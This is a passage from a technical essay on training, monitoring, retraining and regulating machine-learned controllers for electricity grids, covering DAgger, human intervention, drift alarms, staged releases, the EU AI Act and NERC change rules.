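The simplest way for operators to teach a controller is to train a network on records of what they did in each situation. Lippi's action error is a problem here too, because small mistakes lead the controller into states that are missing from the records. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a mistake at each five-minute step and never recovers. It would spend an average of about 38 of the 288 steps in a day off course. Over two days, the average would be about 138 steps, more than three times as many. If the controller always recovered at the next step, the average for one day would be about 0.3.

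DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", gets the missing examples by asking an expert about the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data and train the policy again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

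For example, the policy might switch a line too late and leave a neighbouring line at 104% of capacity. An operator would have acted earlier, so the original records don't include that state. In the next round, the operator says what to do at 104%, and the policy learns to recover.

DAgger needs an expert to answer questions about many states. A hundred simulated days contain 28,800 states, which would take an operator 1,440 hours at 3 minutes each. Asking only about states in which a line is above 95% of its capacity would reduce this to 72 hours, if those states make up 5% of the total. The policy also has to make mistakes before the expert can respond to them, which is fine in a simulator but not on a live grid.

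*UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on physical machines, describes two variants that deal with these problems. In HG-DAgger, the human supervisor decides when to take over from the learner. ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how unfamiliar and risky a state is. This could reduce interruptions, but only if the learner can recognize such states, the same difficulty the competition entrants faced.

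### The labour of blocking dangerous trials

People can also block a reinforcement learner's dangerous actions while it trains. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched the learner for four hours and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A second network learned to imitate the person's decisions so that it could take over.

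When the catastrophes were simple, this scheme prevented all of them without affecting the learner's performance. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed because of catastrophic forgetting. However, Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments because it would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

Suppose the blocking network needs 100 examples of dangerous proposals on a power grid, and 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. A person must review 100,000 proposals to find them. At one second each, the review takes 28 hours, but at 3 minutes each it takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If dangerous proposals are ten times rarer, the review takes ten times as long. Like a shield, the blocking network can also miss kinds of danger it has never encountered.

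In 2017, Saunders and colleagues wrote that a human ready to intervene was the only way to prevent every catastrophe with learners that have no model of their environment. Later methods use human time more efficiently. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method in which people help train a detector of unsafe states. When the detector finds an unsafe state, a safe policy learned from human demonstrations takes over, so no person has to choose the correction at that moment. Data from these takeovers then help train the learner.

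*UniIntervene++* describes two more recent approaches. HIL-SERL adds people's corrections to both the original demonstrations and the learner's own experience, so training can reuse them. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The correction does not have to be nearly optimal, because the learner mainly uses the fact that somebody stepped in. This suits operators, who may recognize a bad action immediately but need longer to find the best alternative.

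With RLIF, the controller also learns from the actions an operator doesn't stop. If it takes eight bad actions and a tired operator stops two, the other six receive no penalty. An operator who approves or ignores actions out of habit therefore fails to stop bad ones and also teaches the controller that they are acceptable. Late interventions can cause a similar error. If the operator steps in at 18:20 because of a bad switch at 18:00, the penalty falls first on the latest action, and the controller needs many examples to trace it back to the switch.

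According to *UniIntervene++*, the operator generally still has to monitor the system, decide when to step in and produce the correction in these methods. Its own method gives those tasks to an "intervention agent", with a person as an external backstop. This saves labour, but the intervention agent learns online together with the controller it supervises, so it has the same weakness as a shield trained on live data.

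### Should operators and controllers keep learning from each other?

Mussi and colleagues argue for *co-learning*, in which operators and AI continually learn from each other. The software adapts to the operators' feedback, and the operators improve their *mental models* of the grid, the software, their colleagues and themselves. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works and what it will do next. For example, the software might show an operator that she usually changes generation in situations where her colleagues switch a substation. She might then discover a cheaper remedy, or explain a danger the software had missed.

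This keeps operators active, so they are less likely to lose their skills, and gives the controller knowledge that isn't in its measurements. But the argument is largely about what such a system could achieve, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples are still limited.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studied a risk of changing one member of the team. People labelled objects with the help of an AI adviser called Marvin, which was initially right 80% of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose a "compute" option, which always gave the right answer but had a cost. To do well, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes. After 75 of 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time.

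The teams did better if the new version was compatible with what people had learned about Marvin's mistakes. They did worse if it made new mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust Marvin, even though the new version was more accurate.

For example, suppose a grid controller makes 1,000 recommendations, and the operator has learned that it makes mistakes only in storms. The operator checks every storm recommendation carefully and accepts the rest.

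| Version | Accuracy | Mistakes in storms | Mistakes in calm weather | Mistakes the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| New, with familiar mistakes | 85% | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| New, with unfamiliar mistakes | 85% | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The third version makes 50 fewer mistakes than the old one, but the operator doesn't catch 100 of its mistakes. The operator could catch them by checking everything, but would then lose the time saved by trusting the controller in calm weather.

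Developers can train the new version to avoid unfamiliar mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an earlier method that adds an extra penalty for mistakes the old version didn't make. In simplified form:

total penalty = all mistakes + λ × new mistakes

The weight λ determines how much compatibility matters. The third version in the table makes 150 mistakes, 100 of them new. Suppose another version makes 170 mistakes, all of which the old version also made. With λ = 0, developers would choose the third version. With λ = 1, the third version's total is 250 and the other's is 170, so developers would choose the less accurate but more familiar one. The totals are equal at λ = 0.2.

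*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* adapts this trade-off to each user. On one data set, the best personalized variants improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the gain varied from about 4% to 60% among the users shown in detail. These "users" were categories of people, such as husbands and wives. In a control room, personalization would require a different version of the controller for each operator, and every version would need its own tests.

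Bansal and colleagues' result is a serious objection to co-learning if the controller's parameters change during operation, because an operator can't build an accurate mental model of a controller whose mistakes keep changing. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be on a grid, since labelling objects is much simpler than running a grid and the adviser was wrong far more often than any grid company would accept.

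A low error rate gives operators fewer mistakes to learn from. At 80% accuracy, Marvin would have made about 15 mistakes in the 75 rounds before the update. If a grid controller makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who reviews 60 recommendations per shift would need about 250 shifts to see 15 mistakes. With monthly updates, the operator would see only one or two mistakes from each version.

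Operators' rejections become less reliable feedback as a controller gets more accurate. Suppose operators reject 90% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones. If the controller is wrong 10% of the time, about five in six rejections are justified. If it is wrong 1 time in 1,000, only about 1 in 23 is justified. A controller that treated every rejection as a correction would then learn mostly from operators' mistakes. Reviewers can first separate justified rejections from mistaken ones, for example by simulating the outcome of each choice, but this takes time and works better on stored data than on minute-by-minute updates.

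The case for mutual learning is therefore much stronger if the two sides learn at different times. Operators can get to know a fixed version and practise with it in a simulator while engineers collect and check the operators' corrections. When a new version is ready, its developers can run it on recorded situations and show the operators where its actions differ from the old version's, especially where it does worse. In the storm example, the developers would tell the operator, before the first of the 100 new mistakes, to start checking recommendations in calm weather.

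## Retraining and approving new versions

While operators get to know one version of a controller, the grid keeps changing, so somebody has to decide when a new version is worth the trouble and whether it is safe to use. With approved batch updates, the work runs in a cycle:

1. Engineers detect that the running version no longer fits the grid.
2. They select data for retraining.
3. They retrain a copy.
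4. They repeat the old tests on the copy and add new ones.
5. They run the copy in shadow operation.
6. A responsible person approves or rejects it.
7. The new version takes over in stages.
8. The old version stays ready to return.

### Noticing that a version is out of date

Engineers know about some changes in advance, such as the opening of a new power line. Others happen gradually, with no single date, as when households install solar panels over two years. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, warn about such distribution shift in their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems, published with seven partner agencies.

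To detect gradual drift, engineers need a measure that stays steady as long as the controller fits the grid. For example, they can compare the line loading that the training simulator predicts after each action with the loading that meters record five minutes later. If the error grows, the controller is running a grid that differs from the one it was trained on.

A *cumulative-sum alarm* (CUSUM) adds up small increases in such an error until they become convincing:

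S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the average error on day t, μ is its normal value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0 and can't fall below it. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the error is normally 2.0 percentage points, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.5. Engineers who want to detect a rise of one standard deviation usually set k to half that rise, or 0.25, and h to four standard deviations, or 2.0. On day 5, a new solar farm starts to raise the error.

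| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 2.40 |

The alarm goes off on day 10. No single error reached two standard deviations above normal, so an alarm that checked each day separately could easily have missed the change.

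A lower threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, standard formulas give an average of about 340 days between false alarms with this setting, and about 8 days to detect a rise of one standard deviation. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the figures are about 940 and 10 days.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. If engineers run this alarm on 20 lines, they will get about 22 false alarms a year. If the grid changes in an important way twice a year and each change sets off one alarm, only about 1 alarm in 12 is real. The higher threshold cuts the false alarms to about 8 a year, so 1 alarm in 5 is real, but alarms come two days later. In practice there will be more false alarms, because a hot spell can raise the error for several days in a row.

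The alarm also can't detect a problem that appears only in ice storms until one happens. Engineers can find some of these problems sooner by replaying old emergencies in an updated simulator every few months.

Engineers should investigate an alarm before retraining the controller. The cause may be a real change in the grid, a faulty meter, an attacker or an unusual month, and retraining makes sense only if the grid has really changed. If the investigation suggests that the running version has become dangerous, engineers should restrict or withdraw it immediately, since a replacement may take weeks.

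### Preparing a new version

Suppose a new power line opened on 1 March and retraining starts on 1 June. The three months of new data show how current now flows but include no winter, while the older records cover several winters from before the line opened. Engineers can recalculate the flows for the demand and weather in the older records, using a simulator that includes the new line. This keeps cold evenings and storms in the training data, so the neural network is less likely to forget them.

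Engineers also need to leave out periods with faulty measurements and reserve some recent weeks for testing. Both tasks depend on orderly records. Cremer and colleagues found that 40% of their survey respondents had difficulty standardizing access to data, and they note that a company may hold several incomplete copies of the same data. Two teams could then retrain on what they believe is the same month of data and get different controllers.

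The software behind the training can change too. Cremer and colleagues point out that the code packages in machine-learning software are updated often, which makes their dependencies on each other hard to manage. Engineers should therefore record the exact data, code, package versions and random seed for each new version. Without this record, they can't tell after a failure whether the new data, the new software or chance caused it.

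A retrained policy can turn out much worse than the one before it, as in Shamseldein's frequency study, so it makes sense to train several candidates and keep the best. However, the best candidate probably did well partly by luck in the scenarios engineers used to choose it, so its final tests need different scenarios.

The chosen candidate repeats every test that the current version passed, plus new tests for whatever prompted the retraining. If it does better in 990 of 1,000 scenarios but causes a blackout in one that the current version survived, it should normally go back to development despite its better average. Cremer and colleagues note that tests of machine-learning systems produce more false alarms than tests of ordinary software, so engineers have to examine such failures individually.

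After shadow operation, the person who approves the release needs a list of situations where the candidate acts differently from the old version, every result that got worse, the written limits of use, and the conditions for withdrawal. This person shouldn't belong to the team that trained the candidate. They should also be able to reject it without causing a crisis, which is easier if the old version still works.

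### Releasing in stages and going back

Suppose a company has identical controllers at 50 substations. It runs the new version at one of them for a week, then at 5 for a week, then at 20 for a week, and finally at all 50. Before the last step, the new version has run for 7 + 35 + 140 = 182 controller-days. If a flaw causes a failure on 1 in 100 controller-days, there is an 84% chance of at least one failure before the full release. The chance falls to about 2% if the flaw causes a failure on only 1 in 10,000.

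These figures assume that substations fail independently. They often don't, because 182 controller-days over three weeks cover only three weeks of weather. But staging is most useful when one cause affects every controller. If a heatwave that the new version can't handle arrives in the first week, one substation fails instead of 50 at once.

Old and new versions run side by side during a staged release, and neighbouring controllers can interfere with each other. Before each stage, engineers should simulate the mix of versions that will be running.

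The company also needs to decide beforehand what will make it withdraw the new version, such as the shield rejecting more than 2% of actions in a day, any decision taking longer than a minute, or a line staying overloaded for ten minutes. Software can check these conditions continuously and switch versions without waiting for a meeting.

Restoring the old parameters doesn't restore the old state of the grid. If the new version has split three substations, the old version takes over a grid in that configuration, which it may never have encountered. Engineers can test the handover in a simulator by starting the old version from states that the new one has reached. If the old version uses the last ten minutes of readings as input, it must have those readings when it takes over, so it makes sense to keep it running in shadow operation.

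The old version may be unsuitable if the grid has changed permanently. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when this should happen. They also advise companies to keep a record of a known good state, so staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup.

### What a bad release costs

A rough estimate of the harm from a bad version is

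expected harm = decisions per hour × chance of harm per decision × harm × hours until withdrawal

The chance of harm here is the increase over the old version, because the old version makes mistakes as well.

Suppose a controller makes 12 decisions an hour, and a bad version has a 1 in 10,000 chance per decision of causing €500,000 of damage. The expected harm is €600 an hour. If engineers withdraw the version after three days, the expected harm totals €43,200. If they take six months, as can happen with faulty input data at ERCOT, it totals about €2.6 million.

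Automatic generation control makes 600 calculations an hour, so it would accumulate harm 50 times as fast as a controller that makes 12 decisions an hour, if each decision had the same chance of being wrong and each wrong decision did the same harm. However, a single wrong signal from it usually does little damage.

The estimate treats frequent small losses and rare disasters alike. A 1 in 10 million chance per decision of a €500 million blackout also comes to €600 an hour. A company can absorb occasional losses of €500,000, but a regional blackout can kill people, so the company should set a separate limit on the chance of a blackout.

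The chance of harm is also the hardest number to obtain. Twelve decisions an hour add up to about 105,000 a year. By the rule of three, a full year without harm supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 35,000 per decision, so a figure of 1 in 10 million would have to come from models and judgement.

### How often to update

An update costs money even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the tests and review cost €20,000, 1 release in 20 is bad, and a bad release costs €43,200 over the three days before engineers withdraw it. The expected cost of an update, C, is then €20,000 + €43,200/20, or €22,160.

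Keeping an old version costs money too, for example because it changes generation when it could have switched a line. Suppose this extra cost starts at zero and rises steadily by g = €200 a week for every week of age, so that it reaches €2,000 a week after ten weeks. If the company updates every T weeks, its average weekly cost is

gT/2 + C/T

This is lowest when T = √(2C/g), which is about 15 weeks here.

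| Time between updates | Ageing cost per week | Update cost per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €100 | €22,160 | €22,260 |
| 15 weeks | €1,500 | €1,477 | €2,977 |
| 52 weeks | €5,200 | €426 | €5,626 |

If bad versions stay in service for six months, an update costs about €151,000 on average, and the best interval between updates is 39 weeks. A company that can detect and withdraw a bad version within days can therefore afford to update more than twice as often. Spending less on tests doesn't necessarily make updates cheaper. If the company cut its testing budget to €5,000 and half its releases turned out to be bad, each update would cost €26,600, more than before the cut.

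Real grids don't change this steadily. A controller may work well for two years and then need retraining on the day a power station closes. It makes more sense to update the controller after important changes and real drift alarms, and to review it on a fixed date in case the alarms miss something.

The number of skilled people also limits how often a company can update its controller. In the survey by Cremer and colleagues, about 40% of grid operators had machine learning experts, and about 30% had an internal group for it. A company with two such experts can't properly examine a new version every week, and they would soon be approving versions out of habit. Frequent updates also leave less time to collect evidence on each version.

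### When a controller falls under the EU AI Act

The main binding rules on changing a grid controller after approval are the European Union's AI Act and, in North America, NERC's reliability standards. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

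The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimization or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

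Software that only suggests cheaper generator schedules might therefore fall outside the high-risk category. A controller that can split substations is probably high-risk, even if its purpose is to save money, because a wrong split can cause a blackout. But Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and aren't necessary for it to function. Automatic generation control is necessary for a grid to function, so on a literal reading it might not count as a safety component, even though its failure could be very dangerous.

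A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having an operator approve every action. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The type of involvement can matter only as evidence that the system plays a minor role, such as performing a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Commission published this draft in May 2026, before legislators adopted the final amendment. The section on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (European Commission, 2026), notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

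The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including those for electricity supply, to 2 December 2027.

A controller already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", the term that also decides whether a controller needs a new assessment. A company could therefore run an older controller outside these rules for years, until a major update brought it under them. Unfortunately, this rewards companies for keeping an ageing version. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

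### Which changes need a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems for critical infrastructure do this assessment themselves, without an outside body. The Commission can change this later.

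Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose (quoted in Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*).

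In principle, the Act also allows systems to keep learning after they enter service. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance.

The table below applies these rules to a grid controller. It is an interpretation of the text, because the duties don't apply yet and no court has ruled on them.

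| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Retraining by the documented method, with results inside the documented limits | No new assessment |
| Retraining after which the controller breaks those limits | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| Same parameters, but the controller now acts by itself instead of advising | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
| Live learning without documented limits on behaviour | New assessment once a change affects compliance, which nobody may notice |

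Approved batch updates fit these rules well. The provider can use the first assessment to describe the retraining method, the tests and the acceptable results, and can then release each version that passes. With live learning, the provider would have to know in advance how far the controller's behaviour can change. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that gives mathematical bounds on how much a model's behaviour changes with a given amount of further training, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

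The report is about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and doesn't represent the Commission's position. A grid controller has far fewer possible actions than these models, and a shield can restrict them whatever the network has learned, so it is easier to bound the harm from any single action. Neither limits how much the controller may forget, and a shield can hide that loss.

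For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Every action a controller takes influences later measurements, so a feedback loop is unavoidable. A developer could record which data came from the controller's own actions, keep older and more varied data in the training set, and check each new version on data from other controllers.

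Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action or update of a grid controller. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For a controller that acts within seconds, a stop function and a fallback controller may be enough if operators can use them in practice. The 2026 amendment didn't change the text of Articles 14 and 15.

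Under Article 25, a grid company that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk controller becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help by handing over sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a grid company should check the contract before retraining the controller itself.

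Providers must also monitor their systems after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before these duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Companies that want drift alarms in place when the duties begin will probably have to design them before they see the template.

### NERC's rules on changes

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become legally binding once FERC approves them. NERC's standard on configuration changes, CIP-010-4, covers medium- and high-impact computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that acts every five minutes at a major control centre would normally be part of such a system.

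The grid company must record a baseline for each system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Any change from the baseline must be authorized and documented, and the company must update the record within 30 days of the change. It must also check that the change hasn't weakened its security controls. For the systems with the highest potential impact, it must test changes before making them live, where technically feasible, either in a test environment or in a way that minimizes harm.

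The tests in CIP-010-4, a cybersecurity standard, check security, so a new version could pass them all and still switch the wrong line. The standard also doesn't mention learned parameters. If a company records each parameter file as a version of its custom software, every approved batch update counts as a change and needs authorization. If it treats the parameters as ordinary data, a controller that learns during operation could change its behaviour completely while the baseline stays the same. It would be safer to include the parameters in the baseline and use a digital fingerprint of the file to detect unauthorized changes.

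NERC's approval rules for remedial action schemes come closer to requiring approval of a system's behaviour before it enters service, but they apply only to that type of automatic system.

### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

The guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC covers more of the update cycle than NERC's configuration standard, but it is voluntary. The agencies recommend starting with simple tests on dedicated equipment, moving to more realistic ones with hardware in the loop, and using the production system only after enough testing elsewhere. They also advise companies to keep refining AI models with new operating data and to validate them in simulated environments before deployment. This advice fits approved batch updates better than live learning.

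The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points where a person can intervene. They don't say what the thresholds should be or how long a version should spend in testing, so a company could follow the guidance with either a very thorough approval process or a very weak one.

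Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A supplier could use that connection to install a new version that the grid company hasn't tested. The agencies recommend contracts that require suppliers to explain their AI features and that set conditions under which the operator can turn those features off. A company that wants to approve new versions before they are used should also insist that no update installs automatically.

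### Approval in advance for medical devices

American medical device law has a direct equivalent of changes determined in advance. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance on writing a plan is not binding, unlike the statute and the authorized plan.

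The guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

For a grid controller, a similar plan might allow retraining after a new solar farm connects if the list of permitted actions stays the same, the new version passes all earlier emergency tests, and at most 5 of 50 substations use it in the first week. The plan would not cover a version that needed a new kind of switching action, which would require a full application.

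The main difference from the EU rules for electricity is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients, whereas a provider of a grid controller in the EU assesses its own. A provider under commercial pressure may define the permitted changes very broadly, and under self-assessment no outside body has to review that definition before release.

### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about learning during operation. Its 2024 guidance, a concept paper on machine learning, covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. A manufacturer therefore can't use the paper to show that a system that keeps learning in an aircraft is acceptable, although this isn't a permanent ban on such systems. Retrained versions can still enter service as changes to an approved design.

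The European Parliament and Council also amended the EU's aviation regulation in 2026. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those requirements include Article 15(4), so future aviation rules may have to address systems that keep learning.

Aviation's caution is understandable after the X-15 accident, but a permanently frozen controller would become outdated much sooner on a grid than on one type of aircraft. This is because the laws of aerodynamics stay the same during an aircraft's life, while a grid company may add new lines and power stations every year.

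### Is approval too slow for a changing grid?

Critics of approved batch updates can point out that a careful cycle takes months. Suppose drift detection takes 10 days, investigation and data selection 7, training 3, tests 7, shadow operation 28, review 2, and staged release 21. The cycle then takes 78 days, or about 11 weeks, whereas a live learner can start to adapt on the first day.

Approval takes 2 of the 78 days. The tests, shadow operation and staged release that provide evidence for the decision take 56. Live learning saves most of this time by doing without that evidence. A company can shorten the cycle by running tests during shadow operation or by buying faster computers, but it can't shorten the four weeks needed to observe the controller in live weather.

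Outside approval can add months, as it can for remedial action schemes. The reviewer could approve a plan for routine retraining once, as the FDA does for medical devices, to avoid repeating that delay each time.

Engineers can retrain the controller for many grid changes before they happen. A new power line takes years to plan and build, so engineers can add it to the simulator, train and test a version of the controller for the new layout, and have it approved months before the line opens. They can prepare versions for winter and summer, planned maintenance, and the loss of an important line in the same way. When one of these conditions occurs, the controller can switch to the right version in seconds.

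Using a separate version for each condition is practical only when there are few conditions. A grid with 59 lines has 60 layouts with at most one line out of service, but 1,771 with at most two. For that many layouts, it makes more sense to train one policy that receives the layout as input, and to add special versions only for a few lasting conditions.

The rule that selects a version also needs testing, because it can select the wrong one. If it uses the calendar, it may select the spring version during a late cold spell in April. If it uses temperature, it may switch back and forth between versions when the temperature is near the boundary. A latch can prevent this, as it does between a learned controller and its fallback. When no approved version fits, the rule should hand control to the fallback controller or the operators instead of selecting the nearest match.

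Engineers can also approve a range for each of a few settings and let the controller adjust them continuously. Three settings with nine test values each give 729 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. The controller can then learn within the approved ranges without a new approval, although engineers still have to test how fast it may change the settings. Simulating every combination is impossible for a whole neural network, because even two test values for each of 10,000 parameters give a number of combinations with more than 3,000 digits.

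Approval in advance doesn't help with lasting changes that nobody foresaw, such as a fire that puts a major substation out of service for a year. If the old version is no longer suitable, the company has to rely on the fallback controller and its operators until a new version is ready. If this costs €10,000 a day, a 78-day cycle costs €780,000. It may be reasonable to release a version that can take only a few harmless actions after only a week of shadow operation, while the full version goes through the normal tests.

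The objection is therefore more serious the more often such changes happen and the more it costs to wait. A grid company can estimate both from its own records by counting the lasting changes of the past ten years that weren't in its plans and calculating what 11 weeks of manual operation would have cost after each.

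## Choosing an arrangement for four kinds of controller

A common argument goes from the decision window straight to the way a controller should learn:

1. A controller that learns in operation has to try actions whose results it can't fully predict.
2. Some of these trials will be bad.
3. A person can stop a bad trial only if there is time to review it.

On this view, a fast controller should finish learning before deployment, while a slow one can keep learning as long as an operator approves its actions.

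### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument holds for live trials by fast controllers. A controller that acts ten times a second and picks a random action 1% of the time makes 8,640 random choices a day, and nobody could review any of them in time.

A fast controller can still change after deployment, because it can run with fixed parameters for three months while engineers retrain a copy and put it through a release gate.

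The half about slow controllers is weaker still, because slow decisions provide few examples. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, but a day-ahead planner makes 365. If one day in fifty has severe congestion, the planner sees about seven such days a year. Even ten years without a failure on those days would only support an upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate. Human operators also see few examples. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a control-room employee may never perform them in an entire career, which would leave that employee poorly prepared to approve a controller's answer.

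More time also makes learning less necessary, because a trained policy's main advantage over a search is that it produces a decision almost instantly. With half an hour available, software can instead test millions of options on a model of today's grid.

The argument also leaves out harm. If the worst result of a bad trial is a warm corridor, nobody needs to stop it. The decision window determines who can approve an action, but whether trials are acceptable depends on how much damage they can do. Whether they are worth running depends on how often something informative happens.

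### Fast frequency support from inverters

Inverters can change the output of a battery or solar installation within a fraction of a second. How quickly they have to act depends on the grid's inertia. Just after a generator fails, the frequency falls at a rate of about

rate = f₀ · ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power as a share of generating capacity, and H is the inertia in seconds. If a 60-hertz grid with H = 5.2 loses power equal to 5% of its capacity, the frequency falls by 0.29 hertz per second and reaches 59.5 hertz in 1.7 seconds. With H = 3, the frequency reaches 59.5 hertz in one second.

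A fleet of home batteries with identical parameters can do far more harm than a single battery, because a bad update affects them all. If 100,000 batteries supply 5 kilowatts each, operators can count on 500 megawatts. If an update reverses the sign of the response, the batteries draw 500 megawatts instead, and the grid has 1,000 megawatts less than planned. With live learning on each battery, the grid would soon have 100,000 different controllers, none of them with a test record.

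The closest published work on learned controllers is in simulation. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid, varied the loads randomly between 90% and 110%, and produced 120,000 snapshots. The agents chose actions partly at random during training. For testing, the paper fixed all the parameters and removed the randomness. The agents never controlled the actual grid. *High-Speed Voltage Control in Active Distribution Systems with Smart Inverter Coordination* (2023) also trains offline before online execution. It does use inverters, but to control voltage.

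Learning from operation would be slow here despite the huge number of measurements. If a large generator fails once a month, a year provides 12 useful events. 100,000 batteries would mostly record the same 12 events from different places.

Offline training is therefore the right start, in a simulator that includes the fast dynamics. Later updates are made in batches and released to a small part of the fleet first. People approve the settings and each new version, review disturbances afterwards, and can turn the function off. If inertia varied too much from hour to hour for one fixed policy to handle, as it did for Shamseldein's controller, the inverters could switch between several approved policies according to measured inertia, still without live learning.

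### Regional voltage control

A regional voltage controller coordinates generators, transformers and other equipment, typically every few minutes. Operators may have up to 30 minutes to correct a voltage problem, but a mistake can damage equipment or contribute to a regional blackout.

The best-known learned controller of this kind is Grid Mind, a system for autonomous voltage control developed at the research institute GEIRI North America (Shi and Wang, *Grid Mind*, 2019). According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, developers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. The prototype exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and computed an action in less than 20 milliseconds. It was designed to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses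 without overloading lines.

The prototype combined offline training with "periodic online training", so its parameters changed after the initial training. "Periodic" suggests that the updates came in batches, but it is unclear whether anyone approved them or who could override the controller. On *Grid Mind*, a developer's project page, Duan describes the system's strategies as support for operators' control actions, which suggests an advisory role, but also calls the system autonomous and closed-loop.

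The reported results come from numerical studies of actual grid snapshots. They support the claim that the agents could find good actions for real grid conditions in time. They are much weaker evidence of how the agents would perform over months of live control, where each action affects the next measurement.

Five years after presenting Grid Mind, Shi still called practical deployment "nascent". In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested similar agents with ISO New England, which runs the region's grid. They used simulated grids, including a model of New England reduced from about 21,000 buses to 1,200.

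In one experiment, agents were trained on a model of a 200-bus grid with errors of up to 20% in the impedances of all its lines (impedance determines how current divides between lines). When tested on the correct model, the agents still usually fixed voltage violations in one step, although transmission losses could be higher. In another experiment, an agent trained on the New England model was tested on ten outages, some of them double, that weren't in its training. It corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 test scenarios.

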